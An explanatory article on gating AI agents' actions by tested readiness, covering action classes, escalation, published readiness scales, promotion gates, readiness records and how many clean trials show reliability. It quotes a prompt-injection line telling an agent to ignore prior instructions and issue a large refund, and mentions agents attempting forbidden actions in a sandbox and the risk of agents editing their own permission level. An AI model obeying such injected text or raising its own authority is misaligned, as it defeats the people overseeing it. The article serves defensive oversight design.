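# Readiness-gated execution for AI agents: restricting or escalating actions until an agent is validated for the task

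## What a readiness gate is

A readiness gate is a check that runs each time an AI agent is about to act. It weighs the agent's record on that kind of task against the damage the action could do, then allows the action, sends it to a person or refuses it. The phrase "readiness-gated execution" describes this practice but is not a standard term. Security bodies, software vendors and researchers have each coined their own names for much the same thing.

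### Agents, tool calls and action classes

A language model by itself turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, which are software it can use to look up information or make changes. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components of an agent: a model, tools and instructions. It excludes simple chatbots because the model in a chatbot does not control how the work proceeds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a similar academic definition, describing an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions within an environment.

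An agent acts through tool calls. The model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies details such as an order number. Ordinary software outside the model then runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request. The readiness gate sits between the request and its execution, before the call has changed anything outside the model.

An online shop's customer-service agent might read orders, draft replies, issue refunds and delete accounts. Each of these belongs to a different action class, a group of actions with similar consequences. Reading changes nothing, and staff can discard a bad draft. To reverse a refund, the shop has to ask the customer for the money back. Deleting an account may permanently destroy the customer's history. An action's class depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google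 DeepMind framework (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), classifies drafting an email as reversible, and sending an email, making a financial trade or deleting a database as irreversible.

Now suppose the model misreads the shop's returns policy. As a chatbot, it tells a clerk that the customer qualifies for a refund, and the clerk has a chance to notice the mistake before paying. With the refund tool connected, the model makes the same mistake but issues the refund itself, before anyone can catch it. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, a 2026 qualitative study, draws the same contrast for hospitals, where a clinician can decide whether to follow a recommendation, but an agent may start the actions itself and coordinate several steps of the work.

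Long run times add to the problem. Yoshua Bengio, a chair of the International AI Safety Report, says in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight* that chatbots keep a human in the loop, while agents can work on a problem for hours or days. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report's 2026 edition finds that no combination of current methods eliminates failures, and that agents are expected to leave people less room to intervene before a failure does harm.

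### One refund request at the gate

A customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent calls the order tool, and the gate allows the call because it only reads data. The agent finds the order and the delivery date, then writes a call to the refund tool. To evaluate this second call, the gate starts from three inputs.

The configuration is the exact combination of model, instructions, tools and settings that the shop tested and rated. Rating only the model would be too loose, because the same model behaves differently in different configurations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites several studies in which agents were often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models running as chatbots. A model's good behavior as a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it will behave well as an agent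 with a refund tool.

The gate also needs the kind of task, here a refund for goods that arrived damaged, and the action, here a payment with an amount and a recipient. The task label is the least reliable input. Refunds for a damaged kettle and for a change of mind use the same tool call, so the label may depend on the agent's own reading of the customer's message. Where possible, a careful shop would take the label from another source, such as the form the customer filled in.

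The gate uses the configuration and the task to look up a readiness level, which rates that configuration for that kind of task based on demonstrated performance. The level sets both the agent's authority, which is what it may do, and its autonomy, which is how far it may use that authority without a person's approval. Feng and colleagues, who use the word "agency" for something close to authority, show how the two can differ. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run unsupervised, while one with many powerful tools may stop to ask its user at every step. The shop might likewise give its agent the authority to issue refunds but, for now, require a person to approve each one.

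Then the gate compares the level with the risk of the action. If this configuration's level for damaged goods is high enough, the gate allows the refund. If the shop has only trusted it to draft replies, the gate holds the call and sends it to a member of staff, along with the order, the customer's photograph and the reason for the hold. Raising the level of review in this way is called escalation. If the agent had instead tried to delete the customer's account, the gate would have refused outright, because the shop doesn't let any agent do that in response to a complaint about damaged goods. If the shop replaced the model overnight, a refund that the gate allowed yesterday would go to a member of staff today, because nobody has tested the new configuration.

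A readiness gate has to work outside the model. An instruction such as "ask before large refunds" reaches the model as text, and so do the customer's messages. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a customer who tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund a large sum. In TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an executive of Basware, which sells invoice software, argues that an agent is really limited only by its permissions, so the business system should enforce the limits, not the prompt. For example, the system can let an invoice agent read a supplier's record but stop it from changing the supplier's bank details.

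### What readiness is not

General capability does not establish readiness for a particular task. A model can do very well on benchmarks and examinations, which cover many problems, while knowing nothing of how one firm works. The Basware executive says that a capable model does not know what a legitimate invoice looks like in Germany as opposed to France, or which change of supplier details is the first step in a fraud. Similarly, Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* that a model may pass examination questions and still fail on local protocols and incomplete information. Conversely, Feng and colleagues point out that a less capable agent can act autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks. The Basware executive argues that specialist AI brings prior evidence and can credibly start with more authority, although a firm that sells specialist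 AI has an interest in that conclusion. Even on this account, the agent must still earn its authority in each process.

An agent's stated confidence does not show that it is ready. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, their survey of the multi-agent research field, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn that language models can produce confidence independently of demonstrated competence. Tomašev and colleagues add that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong. An agent that has misread the returns policy will probably be just as sure of the refund as one that has read it correctly. It is sensible to call in a person when an agent says it is unsure, but an agent's certainty is a poor reason to leave the person out unless someone has checked its past statements of confidence against what then happened, in which case the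 evidence is its track record.

Many firms already have an approval rule that looks only at the risk of the action. OpenAI recommends rating each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can write data or only read it, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating can then trigger further checks. Such a rule is simple, needs no testing programme and can't fail because someone misjudged the agent, since it doesn't rate the agent at all. But it treats a new agent the same as one with a long clean record, so the shop would have to send either every refund to a person indefinitely or none. A readiness gate also considers the agent's record. It can still keep the simpler rule for actions so serious that no record would justify lifting the restriction.

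AI companies also set thresholds for judging a whole model dangerous, and these are the easiest to confuse with readiness levels because both are graded scales based on tests. *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a FedScoop opinion article by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, reports that OpenAI has announced that its GPT-6 Astra model reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its safety framework. With the right tools and access, the company says, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That rating concerns what the model could do in the worst case, so a higher rating calls for tighter controls, whereas a higher readiness level loosens them because it means that one configuration does one job more reliably. A model at the critical level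 for hacking may have no readiness level for refunds. The article proposes to replace the question of whether an AI is safe enough with "What authority are we giving it, and what evidence justifies that authority?"

### Where the idea comes from

The idea that a machine's independence can change while it works comes from robotics. In the late 1990s, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues at two NASA centres were designing systems for a crewed mission to Mars. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* defined adjustable autonomy as a system's ability to move among many levels of autonomy during operation. The user, another system or the machine itself can make the change. Their rover needs little autonomy to drive straight for ten metres and a great deal to find evidence of layering in a rock. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to reach Earth and return, so nobody on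 Earth can steer the rover on a long drive, and the crew's time on Mars is better spent on other work than steering it across dull terrain. The researchers also judged it simpler to build a system that can ask a human for help than one that must handle every situation alone.

A later paper, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, models the handover mathematically as a strategy, a planned sequence of transfers of control. In the strategy H(5)A, the agent gives the decision to the human (H) and takes it back (A) if no answer has come by time 5. That default may suit a routine appointment, but a shop that used it would pay out refunds whenever its staff were too busy to answer. The "review" outcome of a readiness gate therefore needs a rule for what happens when no one answers. Mirsky and colleagues regard the choice between acting, asking and transferring control as an established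 problem in this field that has returned with language-model agents. They also note that escalation achieves little if the person lacks the context, time or expertise to decide.

Adjustable autonomy does not require the machine to prove anything before it gets more freedom. The practice of checking every request comes from computer security. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US standards agency NIST, compares older networks to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. Zero Trust, a term that John Kindervag coined at the research firm Forrester, abandons that assumption. A policy decision point judges each request, and a policy enforcement point, as close to the protected resource as possible, allows or blocks it. The criteria in NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) include the requester's identity and role,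 the health of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and whether the user is behaving consistently.

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents, stating that no agent deserves trust by default, whatever its purpose or claimed capability. Classic Zero Trust mainly checks whether the requester is genuine and entitled to the resource. The shop's agent can pass both checks and still misread the returns policy, so the framework considers demonstrated behaviour as well as identity. It defines four levels, from an "Intern" that may only observe to a "Principal" that acts alone within its domain.

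That vocabulary points to the third ancestor, the training of people. Since 2005 medical educators have used entrustable professional activities, an idea proposed by the educator Olle ten Cate. Brunnquell, Al‐Hallaq and colleagues (2025) explain in *AAPM WGEPA Report 437*, an introduction for hospital physicists, that each activity is a specific task with a clear beginning and end, which a supervisor hands over once the trainee has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Supervision decreases in steps as entrustment increases. For example, the scale in *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* begins with watching and ends with supervising others. Supervisors entrust trainees with individual tasks, so the same resident may work alone on one procedure and under close supervision on another. Experience with the method also hints at the benefits and burdens of gates for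 agents. Dutch training programmes that adopted it became three months shorter on average, while Canadian residents and supervisors reported better feedback and a heavier workload from the frequent observations.

The analogy with medical trainees is imperfect. Patil and colleagues, who apply entrustment to AI tools in medical schools, observe that a trainee learns from a supervisor's correction and remains morally accountable. An AI system does neither, and it may get worse without warning when its maker updates the model. A readiness level therefore applies to a specific configuration of the system and, unlike a surgeon's licence, needs renewed testing.

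### Names in use

"Graduated autonomy" is probably the most general label for readiness gating. In robotics, "competence-aware" systems use human feedback to learn when they need supervision. Other names come from particular proposals, which have different grounds for trusting an agent.

| Name | Used by | What permission rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Earned autonomy, agent maturity levels | Cloud Security Alliance | Performance, security tests, incident record, business value and sign-off |
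| Graduated authority | Tomašev and colleagues | Reputation from verifiable past work |
| Governed Autonomy | TechRadar (Basware) | Track record in one business process |
| Authority ladder | FedScoop | What the agent can reach and change, with independent evaluation before the top rung |
| Entrustment | Patil and colleagues | The consequence of an unreviewed error, with local validation |
| Autonomy certificates | Feng and colleagues | A third party's assessment of how the agent behaves |

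All six are designs or arguments. The Cloud Security Alliance also briefly describes one unnamed healthcare team that used its scheme, but with no comparison group. The other five report no trials of their proposals.

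## How readiness levels are defined and recorded

A readiness level helps a gate only if it specifies what the agent may do and when a person steps in. Several organisations and individuals have published such scales, and three are detailed enough to compare level by level. The Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework (February 2026) ranks agents by job title. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes five "deployment readiness levels" for agents inside companies. The Security Autonomy Matrix, described by security specialist Lenny Zeltser for the training organisation SANS, has five levels, from L0 to L4. All three are designs, and the example cases in *CAGE-1* are invented.

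| What the agent may do | Agentic Trust Framework | CAGE-1 | Security Autonomy Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in live systems | No such level | Level 0, Experimental: people try the agent in a sealed test environment | L0, Manual: a person does all the work |
| Read, analyse and advise | Intern: people oversee it continuously | Level 1, Assisted: people carry out every action | L1, Advisory: a person carries out every action |
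| Prepare or perform an action once a person agrees | Junior: a person approves every action | Level 2, Supervised: a person approves before execution | L2, Supervised: a person approves each action |
| Act alone within set limits | Senior: people receive a notice after the action | Level 3, Controlled: people define the limits and the monitoring | L3, Conditional: a person handles exceptions |
| Act alone across an approved area of work | Principal: people oversee strategy and decide edge cases | Level 4, Assured: people review the agent periodically | L4, Independent: a person audits afterwards |

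The most important step is from needing approval before each action to acting within limits. For the shop, this is the step from Junior to Senior, when the agent starts to pay refunds before anyone reviews them. Zeltser calls the equivalent step, from Supervised to Conditional, the biggest jump in authority on the scale. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), another governance proposal, draws a similar line at its level A3, where "failures become actions rather than advice", and places most real-world agents between A1 and A3.

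The numbers in the table happen to line up, but they do not match those on other scales. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance has proposed a six-level scale on which a chatbot that only gives advice is at Level 0. In Zeltser's matrix the same chatbot is at L1, because L0 means that AI plays no part. On the scale of Feng and colleagues, whose levels describe the role of the user, an L4 agent still stops for the user's approval before consequential actions, whereas an L4 agent in the matrix would go ahead without it. A buyer therefore learns little from a vendor's claim that its product works at "Level 4" until the vendor names the scale.

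### What moves an agent up

The three schemes cover almost the same range of permissions but use different criteria for granting an agent more of them. The Cloud Security Alliance relies mainly on the agent's own record, along with security tests and approvals from the organisation.

Sure looks mainly at the controls around the agent. CAGE-1 includes a second scale that, like the readiness levels, runs from 0 to 4. It scores each of twelve dimensions, such as tool safety, human oversight and behaviour on failure, from "uncontrolled" to "assured". Before an agent goes into production, Sure wants every high-risk dimension to reach at least 3, where software enforces the rule while the agent runs.

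In one of Sure's examples, a finance agent receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000. The person asking may create payment requests, but company policy requires a further approval above $50,000. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it, escalate it and write a receipt that records who asked, which rule the request failed and what the system held back. Once a finance approver has signed, the same request goes through. The agent's skill hardly matters here, since an agent that often prepared the wrong payment could still score well on tool safety as long as the controls caught its mistakes. That is a reasonable way to rate a deployment, but it is a poor guide to how many mistakes the staff will have to catch.

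In Zeltser's approach, a person sets the initial level by weighing how much damage a wrong action could do against how fast someone could reverse it, and raises the level later if the agent's record supports the change. *Separating Capability from Permission* adds that, regardless of its record, an agent should not work at a higher level than the accountability its organisation is prepared to accept. For example, a shop might keep an agent that handles deletions almost perfectly at a lower level because the shop is unwilling to answer for the rare customer whose history the agent destroys.

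A level can also be based on performance alone. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) sorts tasks by complexity and defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity at which it meets a chosen success rate. If the required rate is 90%, an agent with a success rate of 96% at complexity 3 and 80% at complexity 4 has level 3.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that instead measures how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the required score, a standby user joins in, at first only approving or rejecting steps, then also giving advice and doing some of the work, until the agent passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. Because an agent at the bottom of the scale would need five rounds, they suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects the agent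 to reach.

Both methods produce measurements that others can repeat, but neither accounts for the consequences of failure. Deleting a customer's account is one of the simplest tasks for a customer-service agent because it takes one tool call, so a scale based on complexity would allow it early. Performance can show how much an agent could do without help, but someone still has to decide how good that performance needs to be, given the consequences of failure.

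### The five promotion gates of the Agentic Trust Framework

The Cloud Security Alliance gives the most explicit rules for moving an agent from one level to the next. It calls these rules gates, and the agent has to pass all five. People apply them only when they consider raising an agent's level, not before each action.

| Gate | Intern to Junior | Junior to Senior | Senior to Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
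| Performance | 2 weeks as an Intern; availability above 99% | 4 weeks as a Junior; accuracy above 95%; availability above 99.5% | 8 weeks as a Senior; accuracy above 99%; availability above 99.9% |
| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | Also a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in | Also adversarial testing |
| Business value | Success metrics, a baseline and stakeholder sign-off | Also a calculation of the return on investment | As for Senior |
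| Incident record | No critical incidents | Also an analysis of the cause of any incident, and a verified fix | As for Senior |
| Governance sign-off | Technical owner and business owner | Also the security team | Also the risk committee |

An agent therefore needs at least 14 weeks to rise from Intern to Principal. The shop's agent would spend two weeks reading orders and summarising complaints, then at least four weeks drafting replies and preparing refunds for staff to approve. The alliance lists reply drafting as typical Junior work and refunds within limits as typical Senior work.

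Some evidence supports assessing readiness on more than accuracy. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mehta that compared agents' scores with readiness ratings from 15 people who lead deployments in large companies. A composite of cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability correlated at 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. This shows that these practitioners considered more than accuracy when judging readiness, but not that their judgements predicted how the agents later performed.

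The performance gate is defined inconsistently. The alliance's table sets the threshold at accuracy above 95%, but its description of the Junior level sets it at a recommendation *acceptance rate* above 95%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it produces a 100% acceptance rate, whatever the agent's accuracy. The alliance itself names approval fatigue as one of the main risks at the Junior level, and when reviewers are fatigued, the acceptance rate is least reliable as a basis for promotion. A firm could correct for this by testing its reviewers. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies that adopt agents, recommends regular exercises with cases whose right answer the firm already knows.

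A percentage also counts every error equally. At 95% accuracy, an agent that handles 200 refunds a week gets ten wrong, and the bar is the same whether each mistake costs the shop five dollars or five thousand. The gates set no minimum number of trials, so an agent could pass after twenty recommendations or two thousand.

The order of the security tests is harder to defend. Adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to mislead the agent, is required only for promotion to Principal. But a Senior agent is already allowed to issue refunds alone, and some of the customers whose messages it reads will try to talk it into paying. A shop that followed the table exactly could let an agent issue refunds before anyone had tested whether it can be manipulated this way. It would be safer to require the test before the agent first acts alone on anything an outsider has written.

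The Cloud Security Alliance presents the thresholds without supporting data, and Josh Woodruff, who wrote its description of the framework, runs a company that offers training and certification in it. The thresholds are best read as one practitioner's starting values. The alliance has since included the four levels in a broader design for governing agents, *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

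### One rating per agent, per task or per action class

The Agentic Trust Framework assigns a level to the agent as a whole. Suppose the shop does the same. In four weeks its agent drafts 1,000 replies, and careful reviewers find 970 of them correct. The agent clears the 95% bar, passes the other gates and becomes a Senior, which may act alone. If it is connected to the account-deletion tool, it may now delete accounts, although none of the 1,000 drafts involved a deletion. Nobody knows its error rate on deletions. If that rate were also 3%, then 100 deletions a month would wrongly erase the histories of three customers, whereas staff could fix the faulty drafts by editing them.

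The alliance's framework partly addresses this by also calling for lists of the resources and actions open to an agent, and caps on transaction size. A shop could protect its customers by leaving deletion off the list, but that protection would come from the list rather than the rating. Someone would still have to decide what goes on the list without help from the rating.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem in open markets where agents hire one another. If each agent has a single overall reputation, it can inflate that reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk jobs. The shop's agent can end up with a similarly inflated score without choosing its jobs. Customer service involves far more drafts than deletions, so any average over the agent's work is in effect a score for drafting.

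As one remedy, the DeepMind researchers propose replacing the single score with a portfolio of credentials. Each credential covers a specific skill or domain, and the party that vouches for the agent signs it cryptographically so that nobody can forge or alter it. A firm that needs a contract translated would search for agents with a legal translation credential signed by a consortium it trusts. An agent with only a credential for drafting replies could not use the deletion tool, because the gate would require a different credential.

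The proposal also separates reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, the private threshold each client sets for a given job. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of a client's threshold for a high-stakes task. The signature on a credential proves only who issued it, not whether the issuer tested the agent well. How much a portfolio should count therefore depends on its issuers, and the proposal has yet to show that trustworthy ones would emerge.

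Other designers have also moved away from rating whole agents. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) assigns each skill one of four trust levels and requires a person to approve refunds above a threshold, whatever the level. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent also has a separate level for each skill, and it moves up only with both evidence of competence on that skill and a recorded human authorisation. MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, is building an Agentic Product Maturity Ladder, a set of benchmarks that measure how reliably a product supports specific tasks.

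A rating per task can still be too coarse, because one task may involve several action classes. To settle the complaint about the cracked kettle, the agent reads an order, writes to a customer and pays out money. Zeltser therefore bases the decision on the kind of action, and distinguishes five: read, write, send, spend and delete. Like the shop's action classes, these differ in whether anyone can undo a mistake, but they also differ in other risks. A wrong read may expose data, and an agent can spend a budget before anyone notices. An agent that clears phishing emails out of staff mailboxes might read every mailbox on its own while a person approves each deletion.

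People who use agents seem to draw a similar distinction without prompting. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) asked students to rate the same general-purpose agent on several tasks. Students trusted the agent least with email drafting, and they wanted to approve its actions much more there than on any other task. It was the only task on which the wish for approval clearly exceeded trust. The paper attributes this to discomfort with an agent that takes an irreversible step without asking. The study measured what users want, not how often the agent was wrong, so it supports separate levels of approval more directly than separate estimates of competence.

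A readiness level should also specify the task, not just the action class. Refunds for damaged goods and refunds for a change of mind both count as spending, but the agent judges the first from a photograph and the second from a delivery date, and it may be good at only one of them. The most defensible approach is therefore to assign each level to one configuration, on one kind of task, for one action class. If a single step falls into two classes, such as a refund that automatically emails the customer, the stricter of the two levels should apply.

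Dividing ratings more finely leaves less evidence for each one. Five kinds of task and five action classes make 25 ratings for each configuration. If staff review 1,000 actions a month, that is an average of 40 per rating, and far fewer for rare actions such as deletions. A coarse rating looks better supported because it pools all the reviewed actions, but most of them have no bearing on the dangerous ones. A sensible compromise is to split ratings only where mistakes have different causes or different consequences. For example, drafts and deletions need separate ratings, but cases involving a cracked kettle and a cracked teapot can share one.

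### The record behind a rating

Readiness levels should be recorded in a document that a gate can read and an auditor can check, because neither can use a level kept only in a manager's memory or a tool's settings. Three proposals describe such a document.

The most formal readiness record is the autonomy certificate of Feng and colleagues, a digital document that states the maximum level of autonomy for an agent with a given model, prompts and tools in a given operating environment. The developer submits a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, nonprofit or company, with an "autonomy case", a written argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or sends the developer back to revise the agent or the case. Other developers and agents can then read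 the certificate in the agent's metadata. A new tool or environment can invalidate the certificate.

The certificate sets a ceiling, and the shop would learn from it that the agent stops and asks when it should, but not how often its refunds are correct. An agent with an L4 certificate could still be poor at the job, so the shop would need its own evidence on refunds before setting a readiness level.

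The World Economic Forum's playbook, written with the consultancy Capgemini, puts the record in the hands of the organisation that uses the agent. Its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile covers one deployment in one workflow, so the same agent may have several profiles. It has seven sections:

- identity and scope
- operating context
- authority and consequential events
- controls and enforcement
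- evaluation evidence and promotion gates
- monitoring, incidents and a log of changes
- sign-offs and the schedule for renewing them

The third section contains a register of consequential events, meaning actions with legal, financial, safety or similar effects. For each one, the organisation records why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, which check it must pass, who approves it and where it goes if the approver is in doubt. The playbook also sets completion tests. For example, the controls section is complete at the design stage only when every limit on the agent's authority has a technical point that enforces it, and no critical limit may depend solely on another AI system for its safety. Test results must be tied to a specific configuration. The World Economic Forum reports no results from organisations that have used the profile, and a small firm may find seven sections a lot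 of work for a simple agent, such as one that drafts emails.

A row of the Security Autonomy Matrix is much shorter. It names one workflow and records the level for each action class, the person accountable for the agent, the point at which someone can approve or undo an action, the harm that remains possible, and the events that would reopen the decision. In the phishing example, removing two legitimate messages in a quarter could be such an event. According to SANS, a first matrix can have just two or three rows describing the authority a firm's AI already has. To stay short, the row leaves out the evidence, which remains in the activity logs.

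Separating a rating from its evidence in this way is risky, because nobody can reproduce the rating without the evidence. The one measurement in this area suggests that levels can change with the evidence. Naik and colleagues built a scale of eight levels, from zero to seven "stripes", that rates how well developers have engineered one released version of an agent. Language models judged 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and fixed rules turned the judgements into a level. The researchers tried the scale on 30 public agent projects. The level stayed the same for 27 of the 30 when the judges saw the same evidence again, but for only 11 of 22 when the evidence changed. The scale rates engineering, not skill at a task, and human assessors might be more or less consistent than models.

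Two practices from that study would suit any record. Naik and colleagues grade the strength of the evidence separately from the rating, on a scale from documentation to independent testing, so readers can tell whether a capability has been demonstrated or only described by its developers. They also allow the answer "undetermined", which they gave for 12 of the 30 projects because the judges had not seen the necessary files. A gate should treat such an agent as unrated rather than estimate its level.

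Taken together, the proposals point to about ten fields. The entries here are for the shop's refund agent.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The exact model version, instructions, tools and settings that staff tested |
| Kind of task and setting | Refunds for goods damaged in delivery, online orders only |
| Level for each action class | Read alone; send drafts to staff; spend alone up to $50 and with approval above that; never delete |
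| Evidence | Number of supervised refunds and errors, who judged them, when, and links to the cases |
| Strength of the evidence | Supervised work in the shop; no independent test |
| Point of enforcement | The payment system rejects any refund above $50 that lacks an approval |
| Accountable person and approvers | Head of customer service; shift leaders approve larger refunds |
| Remaining harm and safeguard | Some customers will send false photographs; staff check a sample of paid refunds each week |
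| Conditions for change | Results that would raise or lower the level, and the date on which the rating lapses |
| Change log | Who set or altered each level, when and why |

The gate needs only the first three fields when a tool call arrives. The other fields are for people who must decide whether the level is still justified, or explain it after something has gone wrong.

The agent must not be able to write to this record, since an agent that can edit its own level has no effective limit. Larsen and Moghaddam keep trust levels in version-controlled files, where every change is signed and anyone can reverse it, and they block language-model agents from writing to the level fields. The World Economic Forum wants its profile to become machine-readable eventually, so that software can enforce it directly. Until then, a person has to copy each level from the record into the permission settings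 of the payment system, the mailbox and the customer database. If someone lowers the level in the record but forgets the payment system, the agent keeps paying refunds at the old limit.

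## How much evidence shows that an agent is ready

The shop's readiness record lists the number of supervised refunds and the errors among them, and someone has to decide how many refunds are enough. Qualification is the process of testing and supervised work by which a configuration earns its level. The amount of testing and supervised work needed rises steeply with the reliability the shop wants, and a short, error-free record proves much less than most people expect.

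### What training changes

The model inside a deployed agent usually stays the same between tasks, so "training" an agent mostly means changing what surrounds the model. Developers can rewrite the agent's instructions, add a skill (a stored description of how to do one kind of job) or improve its tools. Less often, they train the model further on examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output.

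*The Digital Apprentice* uses both methods in turn. The system stores each correction that a supervising professional makes and adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a similar request arrives. The agent's behaviour can change within hours, and developers can undo the change because the model's weights stay the same. Once there are enough corrections, the firm can use them to adjust the weights, and a quality check rejects any update that makes the results worse. *The Digital Apprentice* does not specify how many corrections are enough.

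Improving the set-up around a model can reduce defects more than switching to a better model. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tested healthcare and finance agents built on three models, each with a weak set-up and a fuller one. Over 10,000 conversation turns full of deliberate traps, the fuller set-up cut the overall share of turns with a defect from 66% to 18%. With the middle model, the share fell from 50% to 0.5%, while the strongest model with the weak set-up still had defects in 49% of turns. The smallest model had defects in 52% of turns even with the fuller set-up. The fuller set-up improved instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and guardrails together, so the experiment does not show which helped most.

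Trials run before a change to an agent's configuration describe the old configuration. A team that edits its agent's instructions after every mistake never builds up a record for any single configuration. It would do better to improve the agent first, then freeze the configuration and start counting trials. If the agent stores corrections automatically, its configuration keeps changing, so the team would have to turn off that storage during the count.

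### From rehearsal to supervised work

In most published qualification processes, an agent first practices in a sandbox, then runs in shadow mode beside a person, and finally proposes real actions for a person to approve. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends replaying known failures before these stages and following them with a small live rollout that staff can quickly reverse.

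A sandbox is a sealed copy of the working environment, here with invented customers and no real money. The shop can test account deletions and fraudulent claims there as often as it likes. But an agent may behave differently because the sandbox differs from the real system. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, had an agent install add-on skills in a sandbox and counted how often it tried a forbidden type of action. They counted 4 cases in 54 in an early run and 23 in 53 in a later one. They think the early count was lower mainly because the agent could not run commands properly in that set-up, so it spent its turns checking its tools and never reached the risky step. In another case, the sandbox lacked the installer the agent expected, so the agent fetched and ran code from the internet, which it might not have done on an ordinary laptop.

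In shadow mode, the agent receives real cases and records what it would do, while an employee handles each case as usual. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which proposes a 90-day plan for smaller companies, calls this the most important discipline because it reveals missing data, fragile connections between systems, false escalations and corrections that employees had been making unnoticed. Shadow mode can't show what happens after the agent acts. If the agent would have asked the customer for a second photograph and the employee did not, nobody learns what the customer would have sent. The comparison also treats the employee's decisions as correct, so copying the employee's mistakes doesn't lower the agent's score.

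When a person reviews the agent's proposals, the approved refunds are issued and the shop hears about any complaints. But Taneja and Weber, whose company sells software that gates agents' actions, warn that a record of approved actions measures the failure rate under review, whereas the operator needs to know the rate without it. They know of no way to work out that rate from the record alone. The shop can estimate it more closely by counting every rejected or edited proposal as a failure and having a second person recheck a sample of the approved ones.

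*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording joint work, lists evidence to collect over time, including agreement with human decisions, incidents, task coverage and stability across shifts and teams. It sets no thresholds because they depend on the field. In its guidance on agents, the software company GitLab advises firms to set a success rate "over enough instances" before giving an agent more autonomy, but does not say how many are enough.

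### How many clean trials are enough

A clean trial is a rehearsed or supervised attempt at the task that needed no correction. If the agent gets a refund wrong with probability p, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent that fails 10% of the time has a 35% chance of ten clean refunds in a row, so ten clean refunds are weak evidence against a 10% failure rate.

The upper bound is the highest failure rate still consistent with the trials. By convention, a rate counts as inconsistent if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

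upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small failure rates this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A run of 59 trials without a failure supports a claim of 95% reliability, 299 support 99% and 2,995 support 99.9%. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. If staff review 200 refunds a week, they need less than two weeks to review 299 and 15 weeks to review 2,995. At 40 a month, reviewing 2,995 would take more than six years. Utah asked for 250 reviewed cases in one trial, which, if all were clean, would support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1.2%.

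After ten clean trials, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 25.9%, which is different from the chance that its next action fails. Taneja and Weber calculate that this chance is about 8% if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand. They object to a rule of ten approvals because a flawless agent and one with a 25% failure rate could both pass it.

Real records contain failures, and each one raises the number of trials required. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying automated decision policies, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two to show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%. At 95% confidence, the requirements rise to 59, 93 and 124 trials.

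Some systems instead reset the count to zero after any rejection. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent that fails 5% of the time would then need 392 approvals on average to reach 59 clean ones in a row, while one that fails 1% of the time would need about 81. But a poor agent can keep trying until it passes. Even one that fails 10% of the time will eventually do so, after about 5,000 approvals on average. The 95% confidence applies to a batch whose size the shop fixed in advance, not to the best streak in a long history.

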